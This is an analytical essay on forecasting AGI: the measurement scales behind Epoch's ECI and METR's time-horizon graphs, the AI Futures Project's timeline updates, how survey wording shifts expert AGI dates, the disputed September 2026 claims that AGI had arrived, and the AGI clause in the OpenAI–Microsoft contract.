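To get a date for AGI from even a good index of AI capability, a forecaster has to extend a line through past scores until it reaches a threshold. For this to work, a ten-point gain should mean the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom, and the forecaster has to know which score counts as the threshold. The two graphs people extend most often, Epoch's ECI and METR's time horizon, have problems with both conditions.

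### Three kinds of scale

- An ordinal scale gives only an order. The runner who came second in a race may have finished one second or one hour behind the winner.
- An interval scale also has equal units. Warming from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as warming from 20°C to 30°C. But the zero is arbitrary, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.
- A ratio scale has equal units and a true zero. Four hours is twice as long as two hours.

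An ordinal scale is enough to say that Claude Fable 5.2 is more capable than GPT-4. Saying that AI is improving faster than before requires an interval scale, and saying that one model is twice as capable as another requires a ratio scale.

A measurement can be on a ratio scale even when what it measures isn't. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Gregory Lewis, August 2026) gives the example of a maths test. Someone who answers six out of ten questions correctly scores 50% more than someone who answers four correctly, but this doesn't show that the first person is 50% better at maths.

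### How METR measures time horizon

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where "length" means how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Pay skilled professionals to do each task, and take the geometric mean of their successful times. Most tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can grade them.
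2. Have the model attempt each task six times.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. Find the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

The curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^α),

where t is the human time, h is the model's horizon and α is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and α is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes.

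The 2025 paper found that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

METR has repeatedly explained that a model with an eight-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work alone for eight hours, because it usually finishes much sooner than a person would. It also can't necessarily do a day's work in an office. The professionals METR timed were new to the projects, so the figure is closer to what a freelancer could do in eight hours, and most jobs involve other people and results that a computer can't grade.

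One of the paper's main authors added further warnings in a January note for METR (2026). Horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee was about two minutes. Some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%, but measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at every length. In March 2026, METR had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

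### The same progress on two axes

The ECI graph is nearly straight, which suggests steady improvement, while the time-horizon graph curves upwards. Lewis argues that they show much the same progress. The time-horizon graph also becomes nearly straight when plotted on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same space.

This is partly because METR's formula has the same form as the ECI's, with the logarithm of the horizon as the model's capability and the logarithm of the time a human takes as the task's difficulty. Lewis found that a model's horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% of METR's tasks it completes, so steady gains in that share produce exponential growth in the horizon.

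METR timed real people, so the exponential isn't just an artefact of the formula. Lewis suggests that it arises because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets steadily harder for them. He would need weeks with the textbooks to answer a question from a maths PhD exam, but he doubts that a PhD student who does it in an hour is hundreds of times better at maths.

His best test case is a pair of Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, which had one of 719. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. If minutes of horizon were equal units of capability, this one version update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. The logarithmic scale seems far more reasonable, since it puts the update at 1.3 doublings, compared with about 14 for the climb from one second, roughly GPT-2's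 level, to 293 minutes.

Lewis admits that this may be unfair, because Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its horizon was very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. But the same problem arises with any quantity that grows exponentially from near zero, because its latest doubling adds about as much as all the growth before it.

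The case shows that minutes are a bad unit of capability, not that doublings or ECI points are a good one. The ECI's units come from the S-shaped curve Epoch chose to fit. On a benchmark with a typical slope, that curve counts a rise from 27% to 50% as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, and it fitted the scores equally well. Lewis concedes that the choice of curve mostly affects fine detail, and he worries more about the benchmarks.

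### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

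Lewis suspects that a change in the tests caused at least part of this. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at the same time as reasoning models, which were good at those tasks. The benchmarks released since 2024 also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of earlier ones, so a small improvement in a model raises its score more. The ECI formula is supposed to correct for slope, but this works only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve.

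METR's test also combines two kinds of task. The easiest quarter are mostly single steps that take seconds, and most of the rest are longer projects. Suppose a project has 20 steps, and a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 90% to 95%. Its score on single steps rises by 5 points, while its chance of finishing the project rises from 12% to 36%. Steady progress would therefore look like a sudden acceleration as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones, and METR's graph does bend at about that point.

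Lewis and Epoch can both explain why WeirdML is different. Lewis's explanation is that it is a single benchmark whose mix of tasks didn't change partway through. Epoch points out that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't targeted. Epoch also notes that it has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, since the benchmarks could have become steeper while the ECI corrected for it properly. But he does show that the ECI and the time horizon shouldn't count as independent confirmations of the acceleration, because the same change in testing could have affected both.

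Neither Epoch nor METR seems to have published a reply. One commenter on Lewis's post wrote that "basically everyone who works on the metrics you're talking about agrees with you". In METR's January note, the author had already conceded having no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and defended mainly the long-run doubling time.

That defence holds up fairly well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A large systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Changing the tasks matters more. When METR switched to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR said the switch slightly changed the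 quantity it was estimating.

### Why a forecaster has to choose an axis

A forecaster could reply to Lewis that predicting a date doesn't require equal units of capability, because relabelling the axis doesn't change when the trend crosses a threshold. If the horizon will reach one month in March 2028, its logarithm will reach the logarithm of one month at the same moment.

That is true of a curve whose future is known, but a forecaster has only past data, and what counts as continuing the trend depends on the choice of axis. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The forecast time until the horizon reaches a month of work, which METR counts as 167 hours, depends on how the line through those two models is extended.

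| What stays constant | Growth every 2.5 months | Time from Opus 4.6 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes added | 426 minutes | 4.5 years |
| Rate of doubling | 1.3 doublings | 7 months |

Two models are too few to forecast from, but METR has data going back to 2019, and an exponential fits that data much better than a straight line. That is a good reason to use the logarithmic axis, whether or not a doubling is a natural unit of capability.

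The trend may not be a straight line on a log scale, though. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that four shapes fit the data equally well. If the logarithm of the horizon keeps rising in a straight line, the horizon reaches 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033, with 95% probability. If it curves upwards as a quadratic, the range is July 2028 to March 2032.

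### How long a horizon an automated coder needs

A horizon of 125 years may sound absurd as a target, but forecasters have to stop the line somewhere. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, wanted to date the Automated Coder. This is AI so good that the leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's AI Futures Model originally worked in three steps:

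1. The forecaster chooses the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need.
2. The model converts that horizon into effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.
3. The model projects when a company will have that much effective compute, allowing for growth in hardware and research staff and for the help that AI gives to research.

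Two forecasters revised their inputs in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. He also lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland lowered his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

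Both also had to decide whether the doublings would keep getting faster. There is a reasonable argument that they must. AGI could presumably do any task that people can, however long, so its horizon would be infinite. A horizon can become infinite only if its doublings keep speeding up, because at a constant pace it always stays finite.

| Pace, starting from a four-month doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time to an infinite horizon |
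|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% longer than the last | 64 months | Never |
| Every doubling takes four months | 40 months | Never |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 26 months | 40 months |

In the last row, the waiting times add up to 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. Whether the trend gives a date about three years away or no date at all depends on a small difference in pace that is hard to detect in a few years of noisy data. METR's January note points out that the AI Futures Model's parameter for this can by itself move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

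By August the model's makers agreed that the method had huge weaknesses. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon, if any finite one, corresponds to an Automated Coder. One reason for doubt is that METR's tasks are self-contained, while a software engineer's job includes working with colleagues for months. A model could therefore have a three-year horizon on isolated tasks and still be unable to replace an engineer.

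### Coding uplift and revenue

The August update added two other ways to set the finishing point. The one its authors prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If U is the uplift today and A is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists, then

time remaining = doubling time × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1)).

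Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a finishing point of 20. That gives 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months, or May 2028.

Raising the finishing point from 20 to 32, the value in the full AI Futures Model, adds only three and a half months. Today's uplift matters more, and people disagree about it, though it should be easier to know.

| Uplift today | Basis | Time to an uplift of 20 |
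|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Upper end of a METR study's findings | 33 months |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 months |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 13 months |

METR thought its figure was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff may well overestimate how much AI helps them. In July 2026 METR suggested that output can mislead because AI may use more code to do the same thing, and because people may be producing code they would never have bothered to write before.

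The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points, so a forecaster can guess how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder and extend the trend to that figure. Revenue is easy to count and has a true zero, but it depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers. The trend also can't last long. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, and one of Lewis's readers noted that at this pace it would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

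Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker support for that date than it seems, because all three use the same projection of effective compute and he chose the inputs for each. The authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Even with the same model and methods, they disagreed widely about when an Automated Coder would arrive if technology were the only constraint.

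| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, all of them shifted in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

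Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in August, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because research needs computing power as well as labour. METR guessed in its July note that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive before research as a whole went twice as fast.

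The November update focuses on a milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company reaches it when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This milestone is close to Cotra's idea of parity in AI research. Lifland and colleagues tried several methods of estimating when it will be reached.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
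|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

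The group's forecast of 2027 assumes that companies don't deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of this milestone before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Lewis's question about units applies to "twice as fast" because the phrase compares two slopes. METR measured them on Anthropic's version of the ECI, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If points at the top of that index represent smaller improvements than points lower down, some of the acceleration isn't real. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. If 80% of the acceleration is attributed to AI, as Lifland and colleagues did,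 the 1.4 estimate implies that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.3 (1.4 to the power 0.8), and the full range implies 1.1 to 2.3.

METR had evidence besides the index, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell how much that evidence should reassure them about the units.

It is also unclear whether progress on well-specified tasks leads to a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would have to decide what is worth studying. METR tested this kind of judgement in its next update of the time-horizon work, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains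 Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

### What a vague threshold costs

Kokotajlo's decision to cut the required horizon from three years to one moves the date by only about six months, assuming four months per doubling. Three years is just log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 doublings more than one year. At that rate, even a tenfold error in the threshold would move the date by only 13 months.

His estimate of the doubling time matters more. Going from one hour to a working year of 2,000 hours takes eleven doublings. These take 60 months at his old estimate of 5.5 months per doubling and 44 months at his new estimate of 4, so the revision brings the forecast date forward by 16 months.

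On the ECI, a vague threshold seems to make the forecast date much more uncertain. The highest score in November 2026 was 174, and the trend is 14 points a year. At that rate, a threshold of 180 is about five months away (6 / 14 of a year), and a threshold of 220 is about 3.3 years away (46 / 14). The index has no score designated as AGI, so a forecaster who can't choose between 180 and 220 is uncertain about the date by nearly three years, even if the trend continues.

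This doesn't make the time horizon a better measure, because the two thresholds on the ECI are much further apart than they look. At four months per doubling, the horizon doubles three times a year while the ECI rises by 14 points, so the 40 points between 180 and 220 correspond to about 8.6 doublings, roughly the difference between a horizon of one week and one of seven years. The difference between a horizon of one year and one of three years is only about 7 ECI points. On either graph, a vague threshold makes the forecast date uncertain by the time AI takes to get from the threshold's lowest plausible value to its highest.

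The exact threshold therefore has less effect on the forecast date when progress is fast, provided the exponential continues. If the horizon's doubling time lengthened to a year before AI reached the threshold, choosing a threshold of three years rather than one would move the date by 19 months instead of six, and a tenfold error would move it by more than three years.

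## How much the answer depends on the definition

On a fast trend, a tenfold error in the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs changes its forecast date by only about a year. But rewording a survey question can change the forecast date for human-level AI by almost 70 years. In autumn 2023, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but of outperforming them in every occupation only by 2116.

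### Every task and every occupation

Both dates come from Grace and colleagues, who asked researchers much the same question in two forms. One was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), under which machines do every task better and more cheaply than people. The other was about full automation of labour, the point at which someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both times, they told respondents to ignore cases where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

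Taken literally, full automation of labour can't come later than HLMI. The definition of full automation calls an occupation a "task", so machines that did every task better and more cheaply would already do the same for every occupation. Yet respondents forecast full automation far later than HLMI, as they had in both earlier surveys in the series. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, which 352 researchers answered.

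| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 10% chance | Full automation, 50% chance | Gap between the 50% dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

Only 774 people answered about occupations in 2023, but the gap has survived three surveys, so it isn't a fluke of one sample.

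Other factors in the 2023 survey mattered much less. Whether respondents were asked for years or probabilities changed the 50% date for HLMI by 17 years, a quarter of the gap between the dates for tasks and occupations. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

### Misreading or a real difference

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. They told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They first asked the other group about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then asked them to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Thinking about hard cases may have made that group more cautious. Respondents may also have included physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks, or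 may have predicted when employers would adopt the machines.

The explanation about physical work doesn't fit well with the occupations people named as the last to be automated. Computing and mathematics received the most answers, with 91, followed by science with 77. People who thought robots were the obstacle would presumably have named plumbers and electricians more often.

The explanation about adoption has better support, because specialists have made that mistake in print. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question explicitly excluded adoption. Respondents halfway through a long questionnaire could also have missed that exclusion.

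The way the answers were combined probably magnified any difference. The 50% dates come from the average of everyone's curves, not from the median respondent, so a minority who think an event will never happen can make those dates much later. Suppose everyone else gives the event a 50% chance within 20 years, 75% within 40, 87.5% within 60, and so on.

| Share who answer "never" | Averaged curve reaches 50% after |
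|---|---|
| 0% | 20 years |
| 10% | 23 years |
| 30% | 36 years |
| 40% | 52 years |
| 45% | 69 years |
| 50% | Never |

If picturing a surgeon at work persuaded an extra 15% of respondents that machines would never do every job, the date could move from 36 to 69 years away while most people's opinions stayed the same. The real results fit this pattern, since the dates for a 10% chance, which a sceptical minority hardly affects, were only ten years apart in 2023.

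Also, half the respondents did not consider dates as late as 2116. They gave probabilities for dates no more than 50 years ahead, so their curves after 2073 depend on the mathematical shape that the researchers chose to fit.

Most of the 69-year gap therefore looks like an effect of the questionnaire, since hardly anyone can have meant that machines would do every task better than people seven decades before they could do every job. But part of the gap may come from a real distinction that the wording failed to convey. If "task" suggested a piece of work with a clear end, and "occupation" suggested months of responsibility among colleagues, the two groups were picturing different events. METR's self-contained tasks differ from a software engineer's job in the same way, and AI could master one years before the other.

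The survey's forecast dates are now outdated. In 2023, the researchers' combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI proof on one of those problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations. The survey is still good evidence about the effect of wording, because measuring that effect only requires comparing the groups' answers, whether or not either group was right.

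### Newer surveys, different people

The closest thing to a replacement is the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of an expert panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's 339 members, who include computer scientists, economists and people from the technology industry. The institute's definition of AGI is unusually precise. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

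In June 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* puts the median date at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. This calculation is approximate, since the median answers to separate questions needn't fit together exactly. Quoting 2050 without the condition therefore makes the experts' forecast look about seven years earlier than it was.

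The panel's AGI should be much easier to build than HLMI because it excludes physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks in each occupation and can cost more than a person. Yet its date is later than 2047. If definitions explained the whole difference, the date should be well before 2047, especially after nearly three more years of fast progress.

Volunteers in a forecasting exercise by the AI Futures Project gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That target is at least roughly comparable to the panel's, but the dates are 20 years apart.

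| Who answered | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| AI Futures Project's volunteers, 2025 | AI is better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |

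A difference between two published dates may have little to do with definitions. People who volunteer to forecast AI progress probably expect more of it than a panel that includes economists. The volunteers also have the better recent record. Their combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue growth. The expert panel's median forecast for the best score on a hard programming test was 14% in 2026, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. The volunteers' better record is only a moderate reason to prefer the earlier date, because a programming test is a much narrower target than AGI.

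Only comparisons within one group can isolate the effect of a definition. The two Metaculus questions offer another such comparison. Their medians were about three years apart in July 2026, a far smaller gap than 69 years, and those forecasters had detailed criteria to read.

### "AGI has arrived", twice

By September 2026, the argument over definitions concerned a system that people could use. OpenAI's Greg Brockman welcomed journalists to "the AGI era" on 3 September, but he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Spyglass, 2026). He told reporters that it had come in bits and pieces, not in one big moment as he had once predicted (Fortune, 2026). He thought that people looking back in a few years might date it to about this time, and perhaps to GPT-6 Astra.

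Three days later Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived with Astra. In March he had said that AGI "has already been achieved" (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*), citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw as evidence (TechSpot, 2026). Both claims can be true only if the meaning of AGI changed between March and September.

Huang's and Brockman's companies both benefit from the claim that AGI is here. Huang's post mentioned that Astra had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors took little notice of Huang's post, and Roytburg (2026) tried to explain why in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he added that it was "sort of" here or at least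 close.

More testing could settle only one of the two kinds of objection. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra could easily do everything that is trivial for an eight-year-old. Anyone with access to Astra can test that prediction by looking for a trivial task it struggles with. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, made a similar prediction in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), where he found Astra impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

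Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the term "AGI". She told Information Age that OpenAI's Charter definition, with its "economically valuable work", depends on wages, regulation and whatever else a society chooses to reward. She questioned OpenAI's looser phrase, "generally smarter than humans", by asking which humans, at what, and with which tools. She concluded that Astra had not achieved AGI because there was no stable definition for it to meet. But without a stable definition, no one can say that Astra falls short either, so on her argument the question of whether it is AGI has no answer yet.

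Some reporters covering the dispute also accidentally changed the threshold. Fortune described OpenAI's definition as performing "all" economically valuable work at least as well as people, but the Charter's word is "most". That difference can matter a great deal. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, raising the threshold from 90% to 99% of tasks added 25 years to the forecast.

Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) ("GPT-6 is much more capable, but the industry still has no consensus on AGI") argues that the disagreement over AGI proves it hasn't arrived, since a real arrival would end the disagreement. The LessWrong post about Times Square took the same kind of dispute as a sign that AGI is very close. Both inferences assume that people share a definition of AGI, but Huxiu itself lists four. OpenAI defines AGI by economic value, the researcher François Chollet by efficient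 learning, Google DeepMind by a profile of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic by faster research. People who use different definitions can keep disagreeing however capable AI becomes.

### Astra against the proposed tests

A week after the launch, AGI Society, an organisation for researchers in the field, assessed Astra against the tests that people have proposed for general intelligence since Alan Turing's imitation game. It found that none of the tests was generally accepted. They include making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, holding down ordinary jobs and completing at least eight of ten tasks set by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

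For the imitation game, or Turing test, the entry for Astra is "Prior GPT evidence", so the case for a pass rests on OpenAI's earlier models. Anyone who used this definition would have to date AGI to before Astra, which would make Brockman's announcement late.

To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must produce something original that its designers can't explain from its design. This may be a much lower bar than the test's inventors intended. Nobody can trace in detail why a large language model wrote one sentence and not another, so such a model could pass because it is hard to understand, whether or not it is intelligent.

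ARC-AGI-3, which consists of unfamiliar games, is the test for which AGI Society has Astra's own results. The model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. But TNW reports that Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", and the foundation had warned that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. The games test how efficiently a system learns, which Walsh considers one specific part of human intelligence.

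AGI Society also points out that nobody had tested Astra on several of the proposed dimensions. More testing would therefore reduce part of the uncertainty in September 2026, including uncertainty about whether Astra met OpenAI's own definition. Tech Trenches (2026), a critical newsletter, observes that the launch materials left out OpenAI's own test of economic work, the most obvious evidence for a claim that Astra met the Charter's definition. OpenAI did publish an office-automation score of 41%, which hardly suggests that Astra outperforms people at most such work, though a single benchmark can't settle the question.

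The consultancy Forrester concluded that AGI had arrived, based on criteria it had written earlier. Its report, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, divides AGI into four stages, the first of which Forrester had forecast for between 2026 and 2030. A first-stage system works effectively within a specific domain, under close supervision, on related tasks that take days. It can notice gaps in its knowledge but can't reliably fill them.

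Setting criteria in advance is good practice, and Forrester's forecast came true by its own criteria. But a system that needs close supervision is not "highly autonomous", as the Charter requires, and one that works within a specific domain is not what most people mean by general. Forrester and Walsh could agree on everything Astra can do and still give opposite answers, because the answer here depends entirely on the definition. This fits Irving's comparison with the Bay Area, in which the exact definition matters more as the destination gets closer.

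### When money depended on the word

For several years OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract under which the arrival of AGI would have changed what each company owned and owed. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. In 2023 OpenAI said on its website that its board would determine when the company had attained AGI, using the definition in its Charter. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover an AGI system.

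This gave one party the power to end the other's rights by declaring that a definition had been met, when nobody could measure whether it had. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. The $100 billion profit threshold that press reports later described still requires judgement, though it looks more objective, because someone must decide whether a system is capable of earning that much before it has done so.

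In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last until 2032 and include models built after AGI, so a declaration would no longer cut Microsoft off from the technology. OpenAI would still stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI. The companies did not name the panel's members or specify a test for them to apply in the announcement.

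The panel never had to decide, because the companies rewrote the deal again on 27 April 2026. The revenue-sharing payments now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", as quoted by Tech Trenches. A little over four months later, a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. According to Huxiu, he replied that the term was no longer connected to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a concept for the company's mission. Brockman could therefore welcome everyone to the AGI era without affecting payments between the two companies.

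A calendar date was attractive because so much money is at stake and nobody can dispute when 2030 ends. Suppose, for illustration, that the shared revenue is worth $5 billion a year, and that AI will meet one reasonable definition of AGI in 2027 and another in 2030. The choice between the definitions is then worth $15 billion, and each company can afford many lawyers and expert witnesses to argue for the one it prefers. An independent panel removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but without an agreed test the companies would argue over who sits on the panel instead.

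The case is a good warning for anyone who wants to attach a legal duty or a payment to "AGI", but it is much less relevant to forecasting. Parties to a contract can profit from reading it in their own favour. A forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing an event that neither side controls, such as a score on a test that outsiders run. Vague wording also does a forecaster less harm, because a question that resolves badly spoils one entry in a track record and the forecaster can rewrite the next one.

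The removal of the trigger also doesn't show when the companies expected AGI. OpenAI may have given up a way to stop paying before 2030 because it didn't expect a panel to verify AGI by then, but it may instead have received something of equal value in return or wanted predictable accounts before selling shares. Microsoft had reason to want a fixed date whether it thought AGI was one year away or twenty.
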